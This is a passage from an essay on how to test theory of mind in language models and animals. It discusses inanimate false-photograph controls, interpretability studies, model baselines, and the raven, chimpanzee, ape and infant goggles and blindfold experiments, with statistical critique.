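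Removing these units did similar damage to entity tracking, the ability to follow where objects are as they move around in a text. So although the units had responded differently to stories about minds and stories about records, they may support a general skill that belief stories happen to require more of.

An earlier study, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found no specific effect. It used ten false-belief and ten false-photograph stories with 11 language models. Removing the most active units harmed theory-of-mind scores no more than removing random ones, and removing units picked out with arithmetic problems harmed those scores more than removing units picked out with belief stories. The method may have failed to isolate the right units, because the sample of stories was small and belief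 and photograph stories differ in many words besides those about minds. But the result makes it hard to treat the later finding as evidence that part of the model is devoted to minds.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, made a closer comparison with shorter texts. In a typical item, the cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. In other items, the second colour is the one somebody believes it to be, or its colour in a dream, in a film, yesterday or in a hypothetical situation. The researchers searched three small models for a narrow part of the internal state that determines which colour the model gives as its answer. To test a candidate, they copied that part from the model's state on one text into its state on another and checked whether the answer switched.

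A part that they found using one kind of context also controlled the others, scoring 0.71 to 0.89 on their index of transfer, well above random parts of the same size. Belief did not stand out from the other contexts. These models apparently separate what Alice believes from reality in much the same way as they separate what a painting shows from reality. But the belief items state what Alice believes, so the model only has to store and retrieve her belief and never has to work out what she has seen. A model that tracks knowledge could therefore use the shared mechanism, but so could one that can only remember what the text attributes to people.

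### Why neither equal nor unequal scores are decisive

Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on stories about Ruth and 90 per cent on matched stories about photographs. We can't tell from these scores whether it tracks what Ruth knows. It might treat her like a photograph, using the rule that whatever recorded the keys' location before they were moved still has the old location. But a model that does track knowledge should also pass both, since both require keeping an outdated record apart from reality, and human adults pass both easily. Equal scores show that the stories about Ruth required nothing beyond this shared skill, but the model may still have abilities beyond it.

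Unequal scores are also hard to interpret. If the model scores 95 per cent on Ruth and 70 on the photograph, it may have seen many more stories about mistaken people, and "she thinks" is a far more common phrase than "the log still lists". If it does better on the photograph, that story may be easier, because the photograph shows whatever was there when it was taken, while the model has to work out what Ruth knows from when she was in the room. The tester could reduce some of these differences by adding versions in which nobody moves the keys. A model that can't say what an up-to-date photograph shows has trouble with the question itself, regardless of how it handles outdated records.

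### News that reaches Ruth but not her photograph

A better test uses a difference between people and photographs that doesn't depend on how common the words are. Ruth can learn about the move from a telephone call or work it out from a clue, while her photograph stays the same. The test therefore needs to vary who or what holds the record independently of what happens after the keys have moved.

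One story can contain all the records. Ruth's keys are always either in her drawer or in her coat pocket, and she knows this. She leaves them in the drawer, pins a photograph showing them there to the office wall, and goes out. An office tablet also lists the keys as in the drawer. Her colleague then moves them to the coat pocket. One more event may follow. The model then answers one of three questions, before Ruth returns or sees either record again. The story is worded identically for all three questions, so its wording can't explain a difference between the answers.

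| What happens after the move | Where Ruth thinks the keys are | Where the photograph on the wall shows them | Where the tablet lists them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Her colleague phones and tells her | coat | drawer | drawer |
| A cleaner texts her that the drawer is empty | coat | drawer | drawer |
| The tablet downloads a correction | drawer | drawer | coat |
| Her colleague pins up a new photograph of the keys in the coat | drawer | coat | drawer |

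A model that treats every record as still out of date would get 11 of the 15 answers right, or 73 per cent. One that treats any news as updating every record would get 47 per cent, and one that always gives the true location would get 27 per cent. The cleaner's text doesn't mention the keys or the coat, so a model that updates Ruth's belief only when somebody tells her the new location would get that answer wrong and the other 14 right.

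Testers can also calculate how far an event changes the answer about Ruth beyond its effect on the answer about the photograph:

**effect specific to Ruth = change in "coat" answers about Ruth − change in "coat" answers about the photograph**

Suppose the model answers "coat" about Ruth in 10 per cent of stories without the call and 85 per cent with it, a rise of 75 points. For the photograph, the same answer rises from 5 to 25 per cent. That 20-point rise is an error, perhaps because the call repeats the word "coat" near the end. Subtracting it leaves an effect of 55 points specific to Ruth, provided the source of the error affects both questions equally. A constant tendency to answer "drawer" to one of the questions also cancels out, because it is present with and without the call. The subtraction works less well when scores are close to 0 or 100 per cent, because they can't fall or rise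 much further.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* already reports some of the results for people. In its stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed two small models' answers about her belief in about 99 per cent of cases. When the text stated a character's belief, adding a sentence about what someone saw left the answer unchanged in 95 to 100 per cent of cases.

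GPT-4o-mini also had to combine a character's stated belief about an object's colour with what she saw afterwards. The model gave the new colour 91 per cent of the time if she saw someone repaint the object, and kept the old colour 84 per cent of the time if she did not. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that when the story restated her original belief after she had seen the repainting, the model went back to the old colour every time.

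These stories change what a person sees and hears but include no inanimate record for comparison. Steele and colleagues include the painting, but nothing happens in their texts after the first description. A test combining the two would ask about the colour of the cup in a portrait that hangs in the room while somebody repaints the real cup. The cup in the portrait should stay blue. If a model updated the portrait as readily as it updated Carol's belief, its correct answers about Carol would probably come from a general tendency to update whatever is nearby.

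A model could still pass by using the rule that people can learn things from calls and texts but pictures can't. The rule is true, and having it is part of understanding what people are. To find out whether the model applies the rule to the words in the story or to what reaches Ruth, the tester can keep the call or text in the story but prevent Ruth from receiving the information. The colleague might leave a voicemail that Ruth hasn't played, or ring her while she is asleep with the phone switched off. The cleaner might text an old number. In each case the story still contains the message and the coat, but Ruth thinks the keys are in the drawer.

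## Comparing species, and comparing models

An inanimate control replaces the agent but keeps the same subject. Heyes also suggests replacing the subject, by giving the same test to a species that researchers think unlikely to read minds, such as pigeons. Many kinds of animal have the general processes behind submentalising, so if pigeons pass a test of mindreading, the test probably measures a general process, and ravens or apes may have passed it in the same way. If pigeons fail where ravens pass, a general process is a less likely explanation of the ravens' success.

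### Two caches and a curtain

Heyes develops the idea with an experiment on ravens, which she considers the best experimental work on animal mindreading since 1990. Ravens hide food in caches and steal from each other's. Bugnyar (2011), in *Knower–guesser differentiation in ravens*, had a person do the hiding, which gave him control over where the food went:

1. The person buries cheese in two places, one after the other, while the subject raven watches. One competitor is in view during the first hiding and a different one during the second.
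2. After a delay, the subject enters the enclosure. One of the two competitors is in view on the far side, still shut in.
3. The subject chooses a cache. Only then does the experimenter let the competitor in to go for the other one.

A subject that knows which cache the competitor saw should take that one first, because the other is safe for the moment. The ravens did this from the first trial, so they did not learn it during the test, although the chimpanzees in the paper-bag experiment may have. When the competitor had seen both caches, the ravens went quickly to either.

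The ravens could have picked the cache a competitor had seen by going to whichever one the person made while that competitor was in view. In a second experiment, the competitors therefore sat on a perch, and in some trials a curtain with a window at perch height hung in front of them. The raven being tested could see the competitor through the window, but the lower part of the curtain blocked the competitor's view of the cache. The ravens again chose the cache the competitor had seen when there was no curtain, but showed no preference when there was one. Bugnyar concluded that ravens remember whom they saw at each hiding and also take account of a blocked view.

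At the moment of choice, the competitor could see both pieces of cheese, so its behaviour was unlikely to reveal which one it had seen the person bury. In a later review, *Social Cognition in Ravens*, Bugnyar accepted that the subjects might have used the position of the competitor's head or body during the hiding, but pointed out that the same ravens had failed to learn in more than 100 trials to find food by following another's gaze. He also accepted that following a competitor's line of sight would be enough to explain the result, without a theory of mind in the human sense.

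### The competitor as a reminder

Heyes proposes another explanation, based on research on memory. A reminder works better when it appears in the same setting as before, which psychologists call encoding specificity. Seeing a competitor again could remind a raven of the cache that the person made while the competitor was in view, and ravens may have learned in daily life that going to a remembered cache leads to food. In the curtain trials, the competitor was behind a curtain during the hiding but not during the test. The changed setting would make the competitor a weaker reminder, so the raven would have no reason to prefer either cache.

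This explanation works only if the curtain matters more than other changes to the scene. In the trials without a curtain, the competitor also moved from the perch during the hiding to the ground during the test, yet the ravens still chose the matching cache. A curtain may well change the scene more than that move does, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Heyes suggests adding window trials in which the person buries the cheese where the competitor can see it over the lower part of the curtain. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

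| Competitor during the hiding | Raven follows line of sight | Raven goes by whom it could see | Competitor is a reminder only in a similar setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curtain | matching cache | matching cache | matching cache |
| At the window, view of cache blocked | no preference | matching cache | no preference |
| At the window, view of cache clear | matching cache | matching cache | no preference |

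Bugnyar ran the trials in the first two rows, which rule out the middle explanation. The trial in the third row would distinguish between the other two explanations. In *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016) instead removed the competitor from view.

Pigeons could take the same test. If they chose the matching cache without the curtain and lost that preference with the curtain, they would match all the ravens' results, and the memory explanation would become much more likely. Heyes would also give both species a version with inanimate patterns in place of the competitors. But according to *Gaze following*, a 2022 review, ravens were the only birds that had taken this kind of test.

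### What a pigeon's result would mean

The surer we are that pigeons can't follow another bird's line of sight, the more strongly a pass by pigeons suggests that memory is enough to pass the test. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that memory is or isn't enough. Suppose also that pigeons pass 80 per cent of the time if they have any process that is enough, and 5 per cent of the time if they have none. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that pigeons can follow line of sight, a pass should raise her confidence that memory is enough from 50 to 86 per cent. If she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance, a pass should raise her confidence only to 65 per cent.

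Researchers already face this uncertainty with other animals. *Gaze following* lists dogs, horses, pigs, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys among the species that have preferred the advice of a person who saw food being hidden. Mindreading may be more common than people assumed, or animals may be able to pass the test without it. The dogs, horses and pigs were all domesticated and had plenty of opportunity to learn which people lead them to food.

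A failure would also be ambiguous, because pigeons don't store food and might take little interest in caches. They might also forget one of the two places or confuse the two competitors. An experimenter would first have to show that pigeons can remember both caches, tell the competitors apart and hurry when a competitor is about to arrive.

The same species can pass the same kind of test in different ways. *Position* (Rane, Kirkman and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what AI researchers can learn from the study of animals, describes pigeons that had to pick the picture matching a sample. With 24 pictures the pigeons memorised the answers, but with up to 768 they switched to a general rule. A pigeon that passes a short test by memory might therefore still be able to use a general rule, which the short test didn't require.

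### Which model could be the pigeon?

A baseline model is a simpler model given the same test to show how well a model can score using only shortcuts. The ideal baseline could use every shortcut available to the advanced model but could not track what anyone knows. No available model is known to fit that description, but four kinds come close in different ways.

The simplest model for comparison is an n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the few words before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur. Suppose that in one version of a story, Sean watches Anna move his book from a box to a basket and then leaves. In the other version, she moves it after he leaves. Both end with "Sean thinks the book is in the". An n-gram model that uses only those last words must give the same answer to both, so it scores 50 per cent on the pair. If it scored higher across a whole test, some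 answers could be predicted from the wording near the end alone.

A program that counts words anywhere in the story is a harder baseline to beat. After training on other stories with their answers, it could learn that "watches" predicts the new place and "away" predicts the old one. A high score for this program would show that the wording is enough to pass the test, but not that a language model relies on it.

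Small language models are a second option, because they can learn from much the same text as large ones but are generally less capable. However, they may fail for irrelevant reasons, such as trouble with the form of the question. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites a 2024 paper on this problem by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, titled *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*.

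Base models have learned to continue text but haven't been trained to follow instructions. If a base model does as well as the version its developers trained further, the later training can't be the source of the success. But the base model may still have learned shortcuts from the same stories.

The closest match to a different species would be a model trained on restricted text, because the experimenter would control its whole experience. Two models of the same size could be trained on the same text, with stories about mistaken people removed for one of them. A pass by the restricted model would mean almost the reverse of a pass by a pigeon. It would show that the model could pass without having seen such stories, which would make recalling familiar plots a less likely explanation and tracking a somewhat more likely one. The stories would be hard to remove, because mistaken people turn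 up in novels, news reports and ordinary gossip. Deleting every sentence containing "thinks" would also remove a great deal of other language.

### What models can learn from text alone

The stories about Sean come from *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a language model as a baseline for people, to find out how much of human performance on false-belief tests a learner could pick up from text alone. They wrote 12 stories in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 passages. The versions varied whether the character saw the object being moved, which place the text mentioned first and which last, and whether the final sentence said what the character "thinks" or where he "goes to get" the object. The passages mentioned both places equally often.

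The researchers compared the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-3 gave to the two places as the next word:

**log odds = log(probability of the old place) − log(probability of the new place)**

A positive number means that the model favours the old place, which is correct only if the character missed the move. GPT-3 was right on 74.5 per cent of passages, and people on 82.7 per cent. The human figure excludes nearly half of the 1,156 participants, mostly because they got a question about the object's real location wrong. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3's, so the size of the human lead depends on who is counted. The researchers reasonably preferred the higher figure as a measure of attentive readers, because three-quarters of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place.

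In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same passages to 41 open-weight models from five families (sets of related models from one developer). Fourteen responded reliably, and in the right direction, to whether the character had seen the move. The average score was 56.4 per cent and the best was again 74.5. Seven further models scored between 57.8 and 73.4 per cent. Most of these had 70 billion or more parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is the usual measure of a model's size. The study left out proprietary models, so its best score isn't an upper limit for language models in general.

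In this comparison, the models correspond to the pigeons and people to the ravens. Whether the character had seen the move affected people's answers more than any model's. It also helped predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for each model's log odds. What these models had learned from text was therefore not enough to explain people's answers.

The wording of the final sentence gave a different result. People chose the old place more often when that sentence contained "thinks", perhaps because writers tend to use "John thinks" when John is wrong. The models did the same on average, and the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' effects. A learner could therefore pick up this bias from text alone.

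The same method could test an advanced model in place of people. If simple baselines fully reproduce an effect, tracking what others know isn't needed to explain it. If the advanced model does much better than the baselines, they don't fully explain its performance, but a language model could just be using a better shortcut.

### Why models make weaker baselines

Pigeons and ravens have separate evolutionary histories going back tens of millions of years. Language models mostly learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books, and models in a family may share nearly all their training text. In Trott and colleagues' 2026 study, models from the same family tended to give similar answers. Forty-one models are therefore much weaker evidence than 41 unrelated species would be. The shared text also makes a small model's pass hard to interpret, because the model may have learned the same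 story plots as a large one.

Model size causes a second problem. In the 2026 study, a tenfold increase in parameters came with a gain of about 8 percentage points in accuracy. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for size. Larger models were better at using what the character saw, but their answers were also more biased by the word "thinks", which has nothing to do with what the character saw. If a large model passes and a small one fails, we can't tell from the scores whether the large one tracks knowledge or has a better shortcut.

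Matched versions of a story can help by showing where the large model improves. If it improves only on stories where the shortcut gives the right answer, as newer models did in the tests by Shapira and colleagues, it has probably got better at using the shortcut. If it also improves where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, it must be using a better method, though that could still be a subtler behaviour rule.

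The effect of instruction training is also uncertain. In the earlier study by Trott and colleagues, the largest base version of GPT-3 named the right place for 60.4 per cent of passages, and the latest instruction-trained version did so for 73.4 per cent. The smallest models did no better than chance. The 2026 study found no significant difference between base and instruction-trained models of similar size. A tester who compared only the two GPT-3 models might have credited instruction training with a gain that doesn't generalise.

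Similar scores can also come from different methods. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes puzzles in which people and models had to work out how one coloured grid turns into another. People who produced the right grid stated the intended rule about 90 per cent of the time. Models that did so stated it only about 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise gave a rule that was wrong or that the designer hadn't intended.

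### When a test hides an ability

A baseline model's failure is informative only if the test suits the model. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn that tests designed for people can lead researchers to underestimate other subjects' abilities as well as overestimate them. Early experiments seemed to show that dogs can't track a hidden object. The experimenter put a reward in a small container, carried it behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs often failed to find the reward. Later work suggested that the container had distracted them, and other tests indicate that dogs can track hidden objects.

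Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example for language models. A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and common numbers such as 100 may be single tokens. A long number can therefore reach the model in pieces that don't line up with its digits, which makes it hard to add. When researchers reduced this problem, models did much better. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that researchers should check for hidden abilities as carefully as they check for shortcuts.

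Rane and colleagues make a similar recommendation among five principles from animal research. Researchers should:

- design controls as if trying to prove themselves wrong
- vary the materials
- study the pattern of failures
- separate claims about behaviour from claims about what produces it
- "meet the organism where it is", by giving it a fair chance to succeed

They illustrate the fourth with meerkats, which bring injured prey to pups too young to hunt. Biologists can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults represent what a pup knows.

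The case study in *Position* shows how hard the fifth principle is to follow. It tested whether GPT-4o could work out that if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. The model scored 97 per cent when the prompt listed animals in order of size. Another version, adapted from animal experiments, used seven words in a hidden order. The model chose between neighbouring words and was told after each choice whether it was right. It mastered these pairs within three to five attempts each. On new pairs, such as the second word against the sixth, it scored 40 per cent, roughly chance. Pigeons and macaques can do this kind of task.

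Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make such inferences. But it made them almost perfectly when the prompt stated the order. It may have failed because it treated the six training pairs as separate facts instead of combining them into an order. The pigeons' success doesn't show that they reasoned about the order, because psychologists have explained such choices by association as well as by rules.

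For a false-belief test, a fair baseline needs questions that the small model can handle and a check that it followed the story. The 21 instruction-trained models in the 2026 study by Trott and colleagues averaged 62 per cent when they answered a question and 59.4 per cent when they completed a sentence. In the earlier study, GPT-3 correctly identified where the object really was at both the start and end of the passage on 86 per cent of items. If a small model can't identify where Ruth's keys started and where they ended up, its wrong answer about where she will look doesn't show whether it can track what she knows.

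## The goggles test in animals and infants

A goggles test checks whether a subject uses its own experience of a new screen or piece of eyewear to judge what another agent can see through it. For example, someone who has worn mirrored sunglasses knows that a stranger wearing them may be watching her, even though the lenses look opaque from the outside.

In the experiments with rivals, paper bags and curtains, the animals could see cues that may have accompanied other individuals' behaviour many times before. In a goggles test, the cue is an arbitrary colour, and the subject has never seen anyone act while wearing the goggles. It can't have learned by watching how others behave in red goggles as opposed to blue ones.

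### A screen the subject has looked through

Heyes proposed the test for chimpanzees in 1998, building on a 1975 dissertation by M. S. Novey about how people come to know what others can see. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of mirrored goggles that differed on the outside only in the colour of their rims. It could see through one pair but not the other. Then it would beg for food from one of two people, each wearing one of the pairs. Heyes later adapted the idea to Bugnyar's ravens, with screens in place of goggles:

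1. The raven takes part in many trials where what a competitor saw during the hiding predicts which cache it will go for. The trials look different from one another. The competitor may be behind a curtain with a window, in plain view, or facing the other way.
2. Over the same period, the raven gets to know two screens, a transparent one with a red border and an opaque one with a blue border. (For half the birds, the colours are the other way round.) It has to try to look through both. From across the enclosure, the border is the only visible difference, and the raven never sees another bird near either screen.
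3. In the test, a person hides the cheese while a competitor sits behind one of the screens. The raven then chooses a cache, as before.

If the screen was transparent, a raven that attributes seeing should prefer the cache the competitor saw, and this preference should be weaker if the screen was opaque. The competitor must be equally likely to get the remaining cache after either screen. Otherwise the raven could learn during the test which colour to be cautious about, as the chimpanzees in the paper-bag experiment may have learned about the bag.

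Heyes thinks the test would be more sensitive if it let the ravens learn and measured how fast they did so. One group would get rewards that agree with what the competitor could see, and the other rewards that conflict with it.

| Group | Competitor was behind the transparent screen | Competitor was behind the opaque screen |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards agree with seeing | more likely to get the remaining cache | less likely |
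| Rewards conflict with seeing | less likely | more likely |

The colours predict the competitor's success equally well in both groups, so a raven that learns only about colours should learn equally fast in either. A raven that expects the bird behind the transparent screen to know where the cheese is should learn faster when the rewards fit that expectation than when they don't. Suppose the first group takes 40 trials to choose reliably and the second takes 70. Feedback alone can't explain the extra 30 trials, because both groups got equally useful feedback. This version also suits an animal that understands seeing but needs practice to discover that seeing matters in this game.

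The design is hard to carry out because the opaque screen must not become unpleasant to the birds, and they must be able to see both the competitor and the colour of the border in front of it. Heyes suspects that researchers have avoided the method because easier ones are more likely to produce positive results, though some may have tried it, found nothing and not published. In December 2024, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described experiments with a similar logic but no exact version of her original design.

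### Infants in blindfolds

The first successful test of this kind was with human infants. According to *Role of Self-Experience*, a guide from I-LABS, the institute that ran the study, 12-month-olds understand that a person with closed eyes can't see, but they still look where a blindfolded adult turns. Meltzoff and Brooks's 2008 paper, *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tested whether wearing a blindfold would change this. An opaque blindfold blocked the view of one group of 12-month-olds. A second group saw and felt the blindfold with their view unblocked, and a third had a blindfold with a window in it. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards an object, the first group followed her turn significantly less than the other two did.

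A second experiment used 18-month-olds and a trick blindfold that looked opaque but was see-through when worn. The University of Washington reported that only the infants who had played with the trick blindfold followed the adult's turn. The two experiments complement each other because experience with a blindfold made the younger infants follow less and the older ones follow more. Heyes's concern about screens remains, since an infant who disliked having its view blocked might watch the blindfold warily instead of looking at the toy.

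In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues combined the trick blindfold with a false-belief test. Eighteen-month-olds first wore either an opaque blindfold or a trick one. They all then watched the same film, in which an actor saw where an object was and put on a blindfold before the object disappeared. Infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked where the object had been, as if they expected the actor to search there, but infants who had worn the trick blindfold did not.

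Heyes suggested that the trick group may have found the blindfold less distracting and been more likely to see the object leave. The two groups would then differ in what they themselves knew, and infants who had missed the removal would look where they thought the object still was. She also questioned whether the experimenter had behaved the same way when introducing the two blindfolds.

### Masks and boxes for chimpanzees

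Jennifer Vonk and Daniel Povinelli reported a pilot experiment with chimpanzees in 2011, using buckets with opaque or see-through visors. They found no sign of mindreading, but they tested only two or three animals, with 16 to 24 trials each. A chimpanzee with a 70 per cent chance of choosing the right person on each trial would show a significant preference in 24 trials only about four times in ten. Begging may also be a poor measure. In earlier experiments by Povinelli and Timothy Eddy, chimpanzees begged from people with opaque buckets over their heads, so the chimpanzees may not have been considering what the person could see.

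*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) adapted the infant test for 25 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The experimenters made masks shaped like hand mirrors, with a yellow or blue frame around either an opaque panel or a fly screen. For eight minutes, an experimenter held one of the masks between the chimpanzee and toys and pieces of fruit. She then held the mask to her face and turned towards a toy on her left or right for seven seconds. In the test she always used an opaque panel, so what she could see didn't affect her behaviour.

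The researchers gave each chimpanzee a score for its first four trials, as Meltzoff and Brooks had done with infants. A first look at the adult's target counted as +1, a first look at the other target as −1 and no look as 0.

| Subjects | Opaque experience | See-through experience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants of 18 months | 0.12 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
| Chimpanzees | 1.00 | 1.69 | 0.69 |

The chimpanzees' difference is not much smaller than the infants', but with so few animals in each group it could easily be due to chance (P = 0.32). These scores therefore neither establish an effect nor rule out one as large as the infants'. The full results are more clearly negative. Each chimpanzee came back the next day to be tested with the other kind of mask, and over all trials the chimpanzees looked at the correct target about 60 per cent of the time with either mask.

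Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow a turning head too automatically to consider what the person can see. But chimpanzees can take some barriers into account. In an earlier experiment, they followed a person's gaze about 60 per cent of the time through a window and only 30 per cent when an opaque barrier stood half a metre from the person's face. In the goggles test, they seem to have treated both masks as if the person could see through them.

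The second experiment used competition, which had worked better with chimpanzees before. Two boxes of food stood between the chimpanzee and the experimenter, one with an opaque lid and one with a lid of black fly screen. When the lids were open, the chimpanzee could see through the screen. When they were shut, both looked opaque to the chimpanzee, but the experimenter could still see through the screen. The chimpanzee could reach into one box to steal the food, but the experimenter pulled the food away if she saw its hand.

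The 18 chimpanzees that passed the training chose the opaque box about 56 per cent of the time, or between 13 and 14 times out of 24, significantly more often than the 12 expected by chance (P = 0.036). Ten of the 18 chose it more than half the time. They did no better when the other lid was plainly transparent, although that should have been easier.

A preference this small needs strong controls, and two are missing. First, choosing the opaque box always brought a reward, so the chimpanzees could have learned to choose it. Karg and colleagues found no improvement over the trials, but improvement is hard to detect when the whole effect is about one and a half choices. A group with conflicting rewards, as in Heyes's design, would have controlled for this. Second, the experimenters checked for a general preference by repeating the test with nobody watching, but they used only the opaque and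 transparent lids. The chimpanzees may have slightly disliked the screen lid for reasons unrelated to being seen.

### A peephole for ravens

Bugnyar and colleagues tested ravens in two adjoining rooms, with windows between them that could be covered. When the windows were open and other ravens could watch, a bird finished hiding its food sooner and returned less often to improve the hiding places than when the windows were covered. Both behaviors make it harder for a thief to learn where the food is.

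Each bird then learned to use a peephole two centimetres across in one of the window covers. It watched through the peephole as a person buried cheese next door, and then the bird went in and dug the cheese up. It never saw another raven use a peephole. In the test, the covers were shut except for one open peephole, and a hidden loudspeaker in the empty room next door played recordings of ravens.

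Nine ravens took the test. A tenth did not because it was afraid of the peepholes. When the peepholes were open, the ravens finished their caches sooner than when they were shut (P = 0.012) and went back to improve them less often (P = 0.024). They went back to look at their caches about as often in both conditions, which makes general fear of the recordings a less likely explanation. No competitor was present in the training or the test, so the ravens couldn't have been reacting to a competitor's gaze or posture.

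But all nine birds had learned to use a peephole, so we can't tell how much this experience mattered. Ravens that had never looked through one might have behaved the same way, because an open peephole is a small window and ravens already know about windows. An arbitrary coloured border would not have this problem. The experiment also had no trials that combined recordings with a closed peephole. The ravens heard live birds in the closed trials, so the type of sound changed along with the peephole.

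A thief looking through one open peephole could see only part of the room, but the ravens did not significantly favor hiding food outside its view. They made an average of 2.78 caches outside the view and 1.78 inside it (P = 0.297). They may have understood that a thief could look in but not worked out what it would see.

### Apes and a cloth barrier

In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues added a goggles test to the 2016 film of the man, King Kong and the two boxes. They tested 47 apes: 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. They used two barriers covered in white cloth that looked identical from a distance, but one was see-through close up. Each ape first got to know one of the barriers by watching from a metre or two away for about five minutes while an experimenter moved food and other objects behind it.

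The next day, after a short reminder, every ape saw the same film. The man watches King Kong hide an object in one box, then goes behind the barrier with his legs still showing. King Kong moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches towards the middle for six seconds. An ape that has learned that the barrier is opaque should expect him to search the first box, while one that has learned that it is see-through should expect him to know that the object has gone, and so have no reason to favour either box.

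The researchers recorded which box each ape looked at first and how long it looked at each one. From the times they calculated a score:

**looking score = (time on the first box − time on the second box) ÷ total time on both boxes**

A score of 1 means that the ape looked only at the box where the man last saw the object, and 0 means that it divided its time equally.

| | Barrier was opaque | Barrier was see-through |
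|---|---|---|
| Apes tested | 23 | 24 |
| Apes that looked at either box | 13 | 17 |
| Looking score compared with 0 | higher (P = 0.019) | no significant difference (P = 0.42) |

The scores were significantly higher in the opaque group (P = 0.033), but the other measure, first looks, did not differ significantly between the groups (P = 0.46). The positive result comes from 30 of the 47 apes, because the other 17 never looked at either box.

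This is modest evidence. If researchers check two unrelated measures, they have almost a 10 per cent chance of finding at least one P-value below 0.05 when there is no effect. The strictest correction for using two measures would double the P-value to 0.066. Kano and colleagues had a reason to favour looking time, because it has given more consistent results than first looks in human studies. But first looks had provided the main evidence in the 2016 study. Even if the true difference were as large as the one they found, a repeat with 30 usable scores would reach significance only a little more than half the time.

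The researchers also left out an earlier round of trials with black barriers at one of the three sites. One chimpanzee had been afraid of the black barrier, and the version meant to be transparent was hard to see through. These are sensible reasons, but the researchers discovered the problems only after testing had begun.

The study's design is stronger than its statistics. Both groups watched the same film, so the man's actions can't explain a difference between them. Kano and colleagues also addressed Heyes's objections to the infant study. The same experimenter introduced both barriers with the same movements, and the two groups didn't differ in how much they watched the barrier or the moving object. After three apes that had seen the same sequence of events in 2016 were excluded, the remaining apes in the opaque group had an average score of 0.52, which means that about three-quarters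 of the time they spent looking at the boxes was on the predicted one.

### Trouble with the looking method

Kano's and Senju's experiments both measure anticipatory looking, which is where a subject looks before an agent acts. Results from this method have replicated poorly in humans. The tests usually use two versions of a film, as the 2016 ape study did. In the first, the agent misses only the object's removal, and in the second, the agent also misses the object's earlier move from one place to the other. Kano and colleagues report that recent replication attempts with human adults and infants mostly succeeded with the first version but failed with the second.

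In some of these attempts, people looked at the wrong place significantly more often than chance in the second version. They may have been looking at the last place the object had been, which is the correct place in the first version. Kano and colleagues chose the second version for their apes because it had been harder to replicate, which they thought made it a more stringent test. A habit of looking at the object's last location would also count against the result they predicted in that version. Senju and colleagues had used the first version, where this habit could have helped their infants pass, but it should have helped both blindfold groups equally.

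The largest recent test comes from ManyBabies 2, a collaboration between many laboratories. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, showed 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months animated games of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or didn't know where the other character was hiding. Tracking whether someone knows something is simpler than tracking a false belief. Viewers who took the chaser's knowledge into account should have looked towards the hiding place more often when the chaser knew. Adults did, but toddlers did not.

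In the thesis *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, Zimmer (2025), one of the researchers, reports that the toddlers actually looked towards the hiding place more when the chaser was ignorant. Zimmer suggests that differences in timing between the films, or the difficulty of following them, may explain this. The toddlers did anticipate the chaser's goal in simpler scenes, so they could follow at least part of the game. Some of the testing used home webcams, which are less precise than laboratory eye-trackers, but this should have obscured the expected difference rather than reversed it.

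The adults' results show that anticipatory looking can reveal whether people take account of what an agent knows. The toddlers' results cast doubt on Senju's experiment, because an infant who can work out an actor's false belief from a blindfold should also be able to tell a knowing chaser from an ignorant one. They have less bearing on Meltzoff and Brooks, who measured whether infants followed a turning head. The apes watched a different kind of film, with a quarrel meant to hold their attention, which Kano and colleagues think may help. But the ape result comes from 30 animals, so it shouldn't be given more weight than the result from 521 toddlers until the experiment has been repeated on a larger scale.

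### What the subject learns about the screen

Suppose that a larger experiment succeeded. The philosopher Robert Lurz and the psychologist Josef Perner have each argued that an animal could still pass without attributing seeing to anyone. In Lurz's version, the animal uses the idea of a direct line of sight, which an agent has when no opaque barrier lies on the straight line between its open eyes and an object. A raven could then pass Heyes's test in three steps:

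1. It looks through the red-bordered screen, sees the food behind it and classes the screen as not opaque.
2. It already has a rule that competitors go for food when they have had a direct line of sight to it.
3. It sees a competitor behind the red-bordered screen, judges that nothing opaque is in the way and expects the competitor to go for the food.

The raven has used its own experience to learn about the screen, but not about the competitor's mind. The raven needs a concept of opacity, which Lurz thinks could be as basic as a concept of colour. An animal could class a barrier as opaque whenever it can't see something it remembers is behind the barrier.

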